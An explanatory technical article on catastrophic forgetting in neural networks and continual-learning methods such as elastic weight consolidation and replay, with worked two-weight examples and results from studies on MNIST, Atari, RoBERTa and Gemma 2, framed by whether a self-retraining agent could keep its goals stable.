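# Continual-learning methods that protect earlier training, and whether a self-retraining agent could keep its goals with them

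## How later training overwrites earlier training

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier-learned performance or behaviour when a neural network trains on something new. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, called weights, and training on a new task changes them whether or not an earlier task depended on them. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to limit this loss. Most of its work has concerned skills, such as whether a network can still classify one set of images after learning a second. An AI agent that repeatedly updated its own weights would put its goals through the same process as its skills, and there is far less evidence on whether continual-learning methods could keep those goals stable.

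### What training changes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its weights are the function's adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient. This update is called a gradient step, and training repeats it thousands or millions of times.

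In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 contributes a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, that the pretrained model is mostly good at continuing text and poor at following instructions.

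Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on a fixed set of instructions, each paired with a response that the developers want. The loss has the same form as in pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced. SFT examples usually come from elsewhere and can include answers the model would almost never have given.

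LoRA can do any of this later training with far fewer trained parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a pair of smaller matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, matching the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 pair has 98,304. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the first step. As training continues, BAx can alter any behaviour that W₀x used to produce alone, even though W₀ stays fixed.

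### Two tasks and two weights

A network with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show overwriting. Let task A have the loss

L_A = ½[10(x − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)²]

which is zero at the point (1, 1). The factor of 10 makes task A very sensitive to x, and the factor of 0.1 makes it nearly indifferent to y. Task B has the loss

L_B = ½(x + y − 4)²

and any two weights that add up to 4 bring it to zero. Suppose that the network has learned A, sits at (1, 1), and now trains on B alone. The gradient of L_B is the same for both weights, x + y − 4, which equals −2 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight therefore rises by 0.2 on the first step, and the two go on rising together until they reach (2, 2).

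| Steps on task B | x and y | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.28 | 0.21 |
| many | 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |

The loss on B is now zero, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to 5.05, almost entirely because x changed. Training could have learned B without changing x. At (1, 3) the loss on B is also zero, and the loss on A is only 0.2, about a twenty-fifth as much. Plain descent went to (2, 2) because L_B contains no term for performance on A.

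Freezing both weights at (1, 1) would protect task A permanently, but the loss on B would stay at 2. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a network has learned, and plasticity, which is the ability to learn more. Protecting one usually reduces the other, although the point (1, 3) suggests that the reduction can be much smaller than it is with plain training.

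### The first reports

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, in a network that learned sums. French (1999) recounts the experiment in his review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first trained on seventeen "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then trained on seventeen "twos" facts. Within one to five trials of this new training, its score on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials, the score was 1%, and by fifteen trials the network answered none of the ones facts correctly.

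People also lose old associations when they learn conflicting new ones, but they lose them gradually. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as *dax* with *regal*), then learned to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first list faded as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network with nearly the same procedure, its memory of the first list collapsed.

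Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones did not improve steadily with learning, and in some cases declined. None of the several variants he tried, including one that started with prelearned memory, solved either problem.

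French attributes the forgetting to the fact that many weights take part in every answer. This lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen and keep working when its input is damaged, but it also means that a change that improves one answer disturbs others. He describes learning as movement through a space with one dimension for each weight. The network finds a point that suits the old patterns, then moves to one that suits the new patterns, and the second point may work badly for the old ones. The space also has what he calls "weight cliffs", places where a very short move wrecks earlier learning. The two-weight example has no cliffs, so it leaves out this way in which a real network can forget.

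French's review cites a 1993 study in which McRae and Hetherington showed that catastrophic interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. Language is highly structured, and pretraining covers a huge sample of it, so one might expect language models to forget less than a network that learned sums from scratch.

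### Forgetting in language models

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 combinations of model and later training, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with the checkpoints they started from. On 12 public benchmarks, they found low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from the continual-learning literature. After instruction tuning, losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less.

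Average accuracy would have hidden some of this. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others scores the same as before, but the gains don't help someone who needed one of the lost facts. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the individual questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Without that correction, two models guessing at random on two-option questions would show a right-to-wrong flip on a quarter of them, on average.

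*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that models with up to 12 billion parameters still forget during continued pretraining and fine-tuning. In experiments on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing different parts in turn showed that most of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. (An output embedding is the row of weights the model uses to compute one token's score.) Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with very small gradients can move some distance. Raising a constant that damps such steps, for the output layer only, removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations. Much of the forgetting in those configurations came from movement that the new task did not need, as with x in the two-weight example.

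The type of training may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning for adapting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to scientific question answering. With SFT, the model learned the new task faster but lost more of its old capabilities. Harmon and colleagues studied training on worked reasoning across several models and saw so little difference between SFT and reinforcement learning that they reported them together. Their comparison is broader but less controlled, because their models had gone through different pipelines with different data.

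### Measures of forgetting

The usual score for a sequence of tasks is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Let R(t, i) be the accuracy on task i just after the model has finished training on task t, and let there be T tasks in all. Then

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summing over i = 1 to T − 1.

A model trained on three tasks in sequence might score 80% on task 1 right after learning it and 65% at the end of the sequence. On task 2, it might score 70% at first and 66% at the end. Backward transfer is the average change on these two tasks, (−15 − 4) / 2 = −9.5 percentage points. Task 3 does not count because no training follows it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

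In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in a row, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. With plain supervised fine-tuning and no protection for earlier training, backward transfer was −13.93 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, −10.85 for Qwen3-8B and −17.07 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

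Backward transfer should be read alongside final accuracy, because a model that never learned much can also score well on it. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that any method which restrains learning of the current task can do well on this measure and still end with low accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested a model that gave each of 20 tasks its own small network, using rotated handwritten digits and one pass through the data. Its backward transfer was necessarily zero, but its final accuracy was 56%. Their own method, which stores some old examples, reached 86%.

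Accuracy requires questions with right answers. KL divergence does not: it compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same set of possible outputs. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. If a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and answers it with probability 0.1, and further training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, then with the old model as P and the new one as Q, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037. The order matters, and swapping P and Q gives 0.044. The number can also mislead, because 0.037 sounds small even though the model now answers the request twice as often.

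KL divergence is still useful because it is linked to forgetting. Chen, Zhu and colleagues build on a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues: for a small enough update, the rise in loss on an old task is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one on that task's prompts. The bound holds only approximately and does not cover large updates. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* adds that output divergence does not fully predict how much a model forgets.

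A low score does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. French describes work in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn its first task. It often relearned the task very quickly, even when it had seemed to forget everything, though later studies found cases where the loss was deeper. Harmon and colleagues similarly caution that when a language model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, it may only be that the old prompt no longer brings out the answer.

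### Four families of methods, and what they protect

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight according to how much it mattered to earlier training. Replay mixes old examples, or substitutes the model generates, into the new training data. Parameter isolation uses separate weights for new learning and leaves the old ones frozen or nearly so. The remaining methods keep the new model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, called the anchor, often by penalising the KL divergence between them.

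These methods can protect a skill, a behaviour or a goal, and success with one does not automatically carry over to another. A skill is something a model can do, such as completing Python code, and a behaviour is something it tends to do, such as refusing a harmful request. Later training can weaken one without weakening the other. Harmon and colleagues found that a model with extra training on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue into code. It still had the fact but had lost some of its habit of answering in the form requested. *Beyond Static Models* makes a related distinction between continual fine-tuning, which aims to add abilities without losing old ones, and continual alignment, which deals with preferences and safety constraints. Experiments on forgetting mostly measure skills, and the safety experiments among them mostly measure refusals.

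A goal is a lasting tendency to choose some outcomes over others across situations, and an observer can only infer it from behaviour. Suppose two agents refuse to write phishing emails, one because it avoids outcomes in which people lose money to fraud, and the other because it has learned to refuse requests that contain certain phrases. They score the same on a test set of phishing requests, but they would act differently if each were running a company's accounts and found a false invoice that nobody had asked about. Further training could change how an agent handles the invoice without changing its refusals, and a refusal test would then show no forgetting.

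## Elastic weight consolidation, from Atari games to Gemma 2

In the two-weight example, training on task B moved x and y by the same amount, although task A was a hundred times more sensitive to x than to y. The EWC penalty corrects this by pulling each weight back towards its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

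They expected it to work because a large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, as with task B in the example. One of these settings is probably close to the old weights, and the penalty steers training towards it.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let θ stand for the whole list of weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of the old task and the new one. If the two datasets are independent of each other for any given weights, Bayes' rule gives

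log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A).

The left side measures how probable a setting of the weights is given both datasets. On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B, so raising it is ordinary training on that task. The last term does not contain θ, so training can ignore it. The remaining term, log p(θ | D_A), measures how probable the same weights were after task A alone. It contains everything that task A's data can contribute, so anyone who had it could discard the old examples.

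Nobody can compute it exactly, because it assigns a probability to every possible combination of weights. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ_old, the weights at the end of task A. The width of the curve comes from the curvature of the loss, a procedure known as the Laplace approximation. Training on A stopped at a minimum, where the slope is zero, so close to that point the loss rises with the square of the distance moved:

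−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (θ_i − θ_i,old)(θ_j − θ_j,old).

H_ij is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. If H_ii is large, even a small change in weight i makes the old data much less probable.

A network with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion of these second derivatives, so EWC takes two shortcuts. It drops every term that pairs two different weights, which leaves one number per weight. It then replaces that number with the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to the weight:

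F_i = average of [∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i]², computed at θ_old.

Here x ranges over inputs from the old task, and y over the network's possible answers, weighted by the probability the network gives each one. Near a minimum where the network predicts well, F_i is close to the second derivative, but calculating it takes only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. F_i is also never negative, so moving a weight away from its old value can't lower the penalty.

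Strictly, the derivation multiplies each F_i by the number of old examples. EWC puts an adjustable number, λ, in that place, and training on the new task minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)².

A higher λ gives more stability and less plasticity. The penalty requires two stored numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance, and no old examples. (For small changes, the same sum also approximates the KL divergence between the old and new outputs.)

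### The two weights again

The second derivatives of task A's loss are 10 for x and 0.1 for y, so F = (10, 0.1). With λ = 1, training on task B now minimises

½(x + y − 4)² + ½[10(x − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)²].

At the minimum, the gradient for each weight is zero:

(x + y − 4) + 10(x − 1) = 0

(x + y − 4) + 0.1(y − 1) = 0

Both equations begin with the same term, so 10(x − 1) must equal 0.1(y − 1), which means y moves a hundred times as far as x. The solution is about (1.02, 2.80).

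| Training on task B | x and y | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00, 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal pull of 1 on both weights | 1.67, 1.67 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Equal pull of 5.05 on both weights | 1.28, 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 1.02, 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 1.01, 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A pull that acts equally on x and y can't do well on both tasks at any strength, because it resists the harmless movement in y as much as the harmful movement in x. The pull of 5.05, the average of the two Fisher values, leaves half of task B unlearned and still does worse on A than EWC does. EWC also has a trade-off, but a much milder one, as the last row shows.

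The example favors EWC because task A's loss is exactly quadratic and has no term that combines x with y. If task A instead depended only on the difference between the weights, with loss ½(x − y)², raising both equally would not increase that loss, and (2, 2) would solve both tasks perfectly. But the second derivative for each weight taken alone is 1, so EWC would apply an equal pull of 1 to each and stop at (1.67, 1.67), with a loss of 0.22 on B and no benefit to A. If task A depended on the sum of the weights, EWC would protect it too little, because raising both equally would increase A's loss by twice the penalty.

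### Shuffled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same random way. Each task needed a different solution but was as hard as the original, because a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. The network trained on one rearrangement for a fixed time, then moved to the next and never saw the earlier data again.

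In the first comparison, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three such tasks in turn. With plain training, accuracy on the first task fell when the second began, and further with the third. Pulling every weight equally toward its old value reduced the forgetting, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. The three methods ranked in the same order as in the two-weight table.

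A second comparison used longer sequences of tasks and took more steps to improve the rival method, dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier studies using dropout had achieved reasonable results on no more than two rearrangements. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each experiment. If the dropout network's error across all the tasks so far kept rising, they also stopped training on the current task early and restored the best weights. The dropout network still got worse as tasks accumulated, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

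To test whether EWC had divided the network into separate parts for separate tasks, they then compared the Fisher information for pairs of tasks, layer by layer, in a network with six hidden layers. When two tasks differed only in how the pixels in a central 8-by-8 square were arranged, the network used much the same weights for both in every layer. When the rearranged square was 26 by 26, nearly the whole image, the early layers used different weights for each task, but the layers near the output were still shared. This makes sense, since rearranging the pixels did not change the ten possible answers.

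EWC drops the interactions between weights. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* presents a later method that keeps the interactions within each layer, in compressed form, and reports over 90% test accuracy across 50 rearrangements of MNIST.

### Ten Atari games

The second set of experiments used Atari 2600 video games. The learner was a deep Q-network, which takes in the screen and estimates how much future score each joystick action will bring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from 19 that such a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. The agent played the games in random order, each for an extended period, and games could repeat. At intervals, the experimenters tested it on all ten without letting it learn from the tests. They repeated this with ten different sets of games and four random starts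 for each set.

For each game, a score of 0 meant random play and 1 meant human-level play. Scores above 1 counted as 1, so the highest possible total across the ten games was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, the total rose steadily over 500 million frames of play, according to DeepMind's announcement (2017). The two totals diverged once protected games began to reappear in the schedule.

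The agent also had to know which game it was playing, both to choose the right importances and to act well. In the main experiment nobody told it. It worked this out with a procedure based on an algorithm called Forget Me Not, which kept a simple statistical model of the screen for each game it had met, recording how often each pixel took each value. The procedure ran over short windows of play:

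1. Every model updated itself on the new frames.
2. The model that best explained the frames kept its update, and the others went back to their earlier state.
3. If a blank spare model explained the frames best, the procedure treated the game as new and created another spare.

As a control, the experimenters gave a second agent the true name of the game, and it did only slightly better. But Atari screens are easy to tell apart. Two tasks that looked alike but required different behaviour would be a harder test for a system that models only the screen.

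The agent had other protections besides EWC. It kept a separate buffer of recent play for each game it recognised and replayed it while learning, and each layer of its network had a small set of adjustments for each game. The network also had about four times as many weights as the standard one. The control without EWC shows that the penalty was necessary for the result, but not how well it would have worked without these additions. The penalty for a game took effect only after 20 million frames of that game, so the agent had time to learn it first.

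Even so, the agent did not match ten separate networks that each learned a single game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected the Fisher estimates of each weight's importance, and tested them by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly over all the weights, so the estimates were informative. They then added noise only where the Fisher information implied it should have no effect, and the score dropped as much as it had with the noise that mostly avoided the important weights. EWC had therefore treated some weights as free to change when they were not, and they thought this was probably its main limitation.

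### A third task

The derivation covers two tasks. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, with a separate penalty for each. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that using separate penalties counts the first task twice.

A single weight w is enough to see why. Suppose tasks A, B and C have the losses ½w², ½(w − 3)² and ½(w − 6)², so that they would prefer w to be 0, 3 and 6. Training on all three at once would settle on the average, 3. Now let the weight learn them in order, with λ and every F equal to 1. After A it is at 0. Training on B, with a penalty around 0, takes it to 1.5, halfway between the two tasks. For task C, separate penalties around 0 and 1.5 give

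½(w − 6)² + ½w² + ½(w − 1.5)²,

which is lowest at w = 2.5. This is too close to A's preferred value, because the 1.5 was already a compromise with A and the penalty around 0 adds A's pull again. Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the importances of all the earlier tasks. The pull around 1.5 then has a strength of 2, and the minimum is at 3, as it should be.

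Huszár noted that the error might never appear in experiments, because giving later tasks a higher λ partly cancels it, and an automatic search for the best settings could do this without anyone noticing. Huszár (2018), in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, raised the objection in the journal that had published EWC, while calling the method "remarkably effective". Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, accepted that the two forms differ beyond two tasks, but defended their own penalty as empirically valid. The two positions are compatible, because separate penalties can reduce forgetting well even though they favour the earliest tasks.

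The corrected form is also cheaper. Separate penalties need a new set of old weights and importances for every task, while the single penalty needs one set of weights and one running sum, however many tasks there have been. Researchers usually call this version online EWC. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses it on language models, with the update

new running sum = γ × old running sum + importances from the latest task.

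The study rescales each task's importances to have the same average as the first task's before adding them together. Otherwise a task that happened to produce large gradients would dominate the sum.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how long protection lasts. The study sets it to 1, so nothing fades, but the springs get stiffer with every task. In the one-weight example, the second task moved w halfway to its preferred value, the third moved it a third of the way, and the hundredth would move it one hundredth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simple network of fixed size under EWC, in which the share of a new task's information that the network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. With γ = 0.9, the springs would stop stiffening at about ten tasks' worth of importance and learning could continue, but after ten more tasks the first task's importances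 would count for 35% of their original value.

### Ways of measuring importance

The 2016 paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and its authors released no code, so programmers computed it in different ways. Van de Ven (2025) found several of these methods in use and compared five in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*.

They differ mainly in which answers they use. The exact method computes a gradient for every answer the network could give and weights each by its probability. A method that needs less compute draws one answer at random from the network's predictions. The "empirical" method uses only the correct answer, which can give a very different result when the network is confident. For example, if a network chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the exact Fisher information for the single number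 that sets this probability is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The empirical version is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth as much.

The fifth method adds together the gradients of many examples before squaring them, because this is convenient in the software library PyTorch. If two examples push a weight in opposite directions with gradients of 0.1 and −0.1, the average of the squares is 0.01, but the square of the sum is zero, so a weight that matters to both examples appears not to matter. Van de Ven thinks this version is probably the most widely used.

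He ran all five on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which he split into five tasks of two classes each. Each result is the average of 30 runs with the best λ for that method.

| Importances computed from | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all old examples | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Every possible label, 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the predictions | 83.77% | 817 s |
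| The correct label only | 83.28% | 817 s |
| The correct label, gradients added in groups of 128 | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.53% | 627 s |

van de Ven concludes that exact computation is better, and that researchers who are short of computing power should use fewer examples instead of a cruder formula. The second row supports this advice, since it costs little more than no EWC at all. The advantage in accuracy is less certain. The gap between the exact and empirical methods is 1.6 percentage points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the gap could partly be chance.

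The choice of method has a clearer effect on λ. On a similar test with MNIST digits, all five methods reached about 99%, compared with 85% without EWC, but the grouped version needed a λ orders of magnitude higher than the exact one. Anyone who copied λ from a paper that used a different formula could end up with almost no protection, or with a network that barely learned. Van de Ven therefore suspects that many published results understate what EWC can do.

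The timing of the calculation can matter too. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) computed importances from the gradients of the training loss after the network had finished learning. By then the gradients were close to zero, and so were the importances. The penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect. To fix this, the study computed the importances at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable, although the method's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum.

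### Unannounced tasks

In van de Ven's tests, each pair of classes has its own output layer, and the tester tells the network which layer to use. To classify a 0, the network only has to choose between 0 and 1. EWC does much worse when a single output layer covers all ten digits and the tester doesn't tell the network which task an image comes from.

This happens because the network never learns to compare digits from different tasks. It learns to tell 0 from 1 in the first task and 8 from 9 in the last, but never 0 from 8. EWC's penalty approximates the loss on earlier tasks, which didn't include that comparison either, so even a perfect penalty would not supply it. Training on the last task also raises the scores for 8 and 9. The weights leading to those two outputs had no importance for earlier tasks, so EWC leaves them free to grow until the network answers 8 or 9 even when it sees a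 0. Replay avoids this by putting old and new examples in the same training batch.

Language models are less exposed to this problem because they use one set of tokens for everything, and the prompt usually makes the task clear, much as the screen did in the Atari experiment. A second difficulty does affect them. EWC records the weights and computes their importance when a task ends, but new training data may change gradually, with no obvious boundary between tasks. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) handles this in reinforcement learning by recomputing the Fisher information every 10,000 steps. This removes the need to identify task boundaries, but some of the recomputations will happen during learning, when the weights are not yet at a solution worth protecting.

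### Early use on a language model

In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) tested EWC on RoBERTa, a model of about 125 million weights that learned by filling in missing words. They trained it further with one pass through more than 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles, then fine-tuned it on general tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on biomedical tasks, such as finding disease names in a text.

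| Further training | General tasks | Biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.30 | 74.69 |
| Biomedical text, no protection | 84.44 | 75.74 |
| With lower learning rates in earlier layers | 87.72 | 74.39 |
| With replay of general text | 86.04 | 77.24 |
| With EWC | 87.90 | 77.28 |

EWC kept most of the general ability that the unprotected model lost, and it also did better on the biomedical tasks. A second EWC run, which used a different method to choose the examples for estimating the Fisher information, kept slightly more general ability (88.01, a relative drop of 0.33%) but gained less on biomedicine (75.90). Lowering the learning rate kept almost as much general ability without storing anything, but the biomedical score fell slightly below the original model's.

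The researchers computed the importances using examples from a large collection of general text of the kind RoBERTa had learned from. This was slow even for such a small model, because each example needs its own gradient. A million examples took about five days on one V100, a leading graphics processor of the time. Developers who adapt a modern language model often have a more basic problem, because the company that trained it has not released the data.

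### Teaching Lithuanian to Gemma 2

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) faced this problem in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They work at Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, and wanted to improve the Lithuanian of Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google has published. They took the 2-billion-weight version that Google had already trained to follow instructions, and continued training all of its weights to predict the next token in Lithuanian web pages. The pages were the first 10% of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a large multilingual collection.

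To compute the Fisher information, they needed examples of what the model already knew. They didn't have Google's pretraining data, so they used MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For each question they took the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer and squared it, then averaged the squares across questions. This is the empirical method in van de Ven's comparison. The exact method would take far more computation here than in image classification, because a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and the method would need a gradient for each.

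The weights that matter for exam questions presumably overlap with those that matter for general knowledge and reasoning. But a weight the model used only for writing dialogue, say, could get an importance near zero, so the penalty would not protect it. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that their use of MMLU still needs a theoretical justification.

They trained the model six times, with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹². λ can be this large because it multiplies averages of squared gradients, which can be tiny. If a typical weight had an importance of one billionth, a λ of 10⁹ would give it a spring of strength 1. Each run and its evaluation took about four hours on eight H100 processors. They tested every version on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

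With λ = 0, which is plain training, English scores fell sharply. Arithmetic also got worse, as it had when the team trained a Llama 2 model on the same kind of text. The team attributed this to the lack of mathematics in the web pages. Accuracy on the Lithuanian benchmarks often ended below its starting level, even though the model now produced more fluent Lithuanian.

With EWC, the model kept more of its English on all seven benchmarks, and its perplexity on English text moved back towards its original value as λ rose. Lithuanian accuracy improved on five of the seven, including school science and arithmetic. The exceptions were Belebele, a test of reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Protecting English probably helped with Lithuanian because the model uses the same knowledge in both languages. At the highest λ, the model scored almost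 the same as before training, which suggests that it had barely changed.

The best setting is harder to determine from the results. The authors say that the model kept its arithmetic skills when λ was above 10⁶ and stopped learning when it was above 10¹¹. Of the values they tried, only 10⁹ lies between those limits, so the evidence that one model can keep its arithmetic skills and also learn Lithuanian comes largely from a single run. Stronger penalties also tended to make the model's Lithuanian less fluent. The perplexity of its answers, measured with another language model, was lowest with λ below 10⁹.

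The importances were calculated from MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks, so the MMLU result is weak evidence, but the other six don't have this problem. A larger gap is that Šliogeris and colleagues compared EWC only with no protection. In the RoBERTa experiment, lower learning rates preserved most of the general ability, and a similar change might have done the same for Gemma 2. All seven benchmarks measured skills, and none tested whether the model still refused harmful requests as it did before.

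### What it costs at 7 billion weights

For a model with 7 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, the weights take up 14 GB. EWC also stores a frozen copy of the old weights and an importance value for every weight. These take up 14 GB each, so EWC adds 28 GB. Separate penalties for ten earlier tasks would add 280 GB, but the running-sum version still adds 28 GB.

Two bytes may be too few to store each importance. In float16, a common two-byte format, any number below about 0.00000003 rounds to zero, and a weight whose importance rounds to zero would lose its protection. Another two-byte format, bfloat16, can hold much smaller numbers but is less precise. Using four bytes per importance would avoid the problem but raise the total to 42 GB.

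Memory alone does not rule EWC out. Training all 7 billion weights with Adam takes about 84 GB if the weights and gradients use two bytes each and Adam's two running averages use four bytes each. EWC increases that by a third, which a well-equipped laboratory could handle.

Several other difficulties help explain why plain EWC is rare in language-model work in 2026. The importances have to be computed from data that represents everything worth keeping, and for most published models nobody outside the developer has such data. The useful values of λ can span many orders of magnitude, and testing each value takes a full training run. The penalty also relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the old weights, and continued pretraining on billions of tokens can move a model far from them.

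Methods that need fewer resources have also taken over much of EWC's role. Many developers now freeze the original weights and train LoRA adapters, so they don't need to store importances for the original weights. Some researchers apply EWC to the adapter, which takes very little extra storage. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen and colleagues sort methods for continued pretraining into replay, data augmentation, changes to the training process and changes to the architecture, with no class for penalties such as EWC. Their general comparison does list two advantages of penalty methods, which are that they need little storage and work when no old data is available.

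Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued in 2016 that replay was impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored examples would grow with every task. For a language model, however, replay often needs less storage than EWC. At roughly four bytes of English text per token, the 28 GB that EWC needs for 7 billion weights could hold about 7 billion tokens of old training text. That text could also stay on an ordinary disk until it was needed, whereas EWC uses its stored weights and importances at every training step.

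## Replay of old or self-generated data

Replay protects earlier training by continuing to train the network on old examples, so the loss rises whenever the network gets worse at them.

### Old examples in the loss

In its usual form, replay minimises

L_total = L_new + λ L_old

where L_old is the loss on a small store of old examples, called a buffer. One round works like this:

1. Before training starts, save a sample of old examples, or freeze a copy of the model and have it write some.
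2. At each step, draw a batch of new examples and a batch of old ones.
3. Compute both losses, add them with the weight λ, and take one gradient step.
4. After the round, add examples of the new task to the store.

Many programmers put old and new examples in the same batch instead of setting λ. If a share ρ of the batch is old, the average loss is (1 − ρ)L_new + ρL_old, which has the same effect as setting λ to ρ/(1 − ρ). A batch with 10% old data corresponds to a λ of about 0.11, and an even split corresponds to a λ of 1.

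In the two-weight example, replaying task A with λ = 1 leads to the same point as EWC, about (1.02, 2.80), because EWC's penalty there is identical to A's loss. The methods reach different points when task A depends only on the difference between the weights, with loss ½(x − y)². EWC stops at (1.67, 1.67) and leaves part of task B unlearned. Replay uses A's actual loss, which is zero whenever the weights are equal, so training reaches (2, 2) and solves both tasks.

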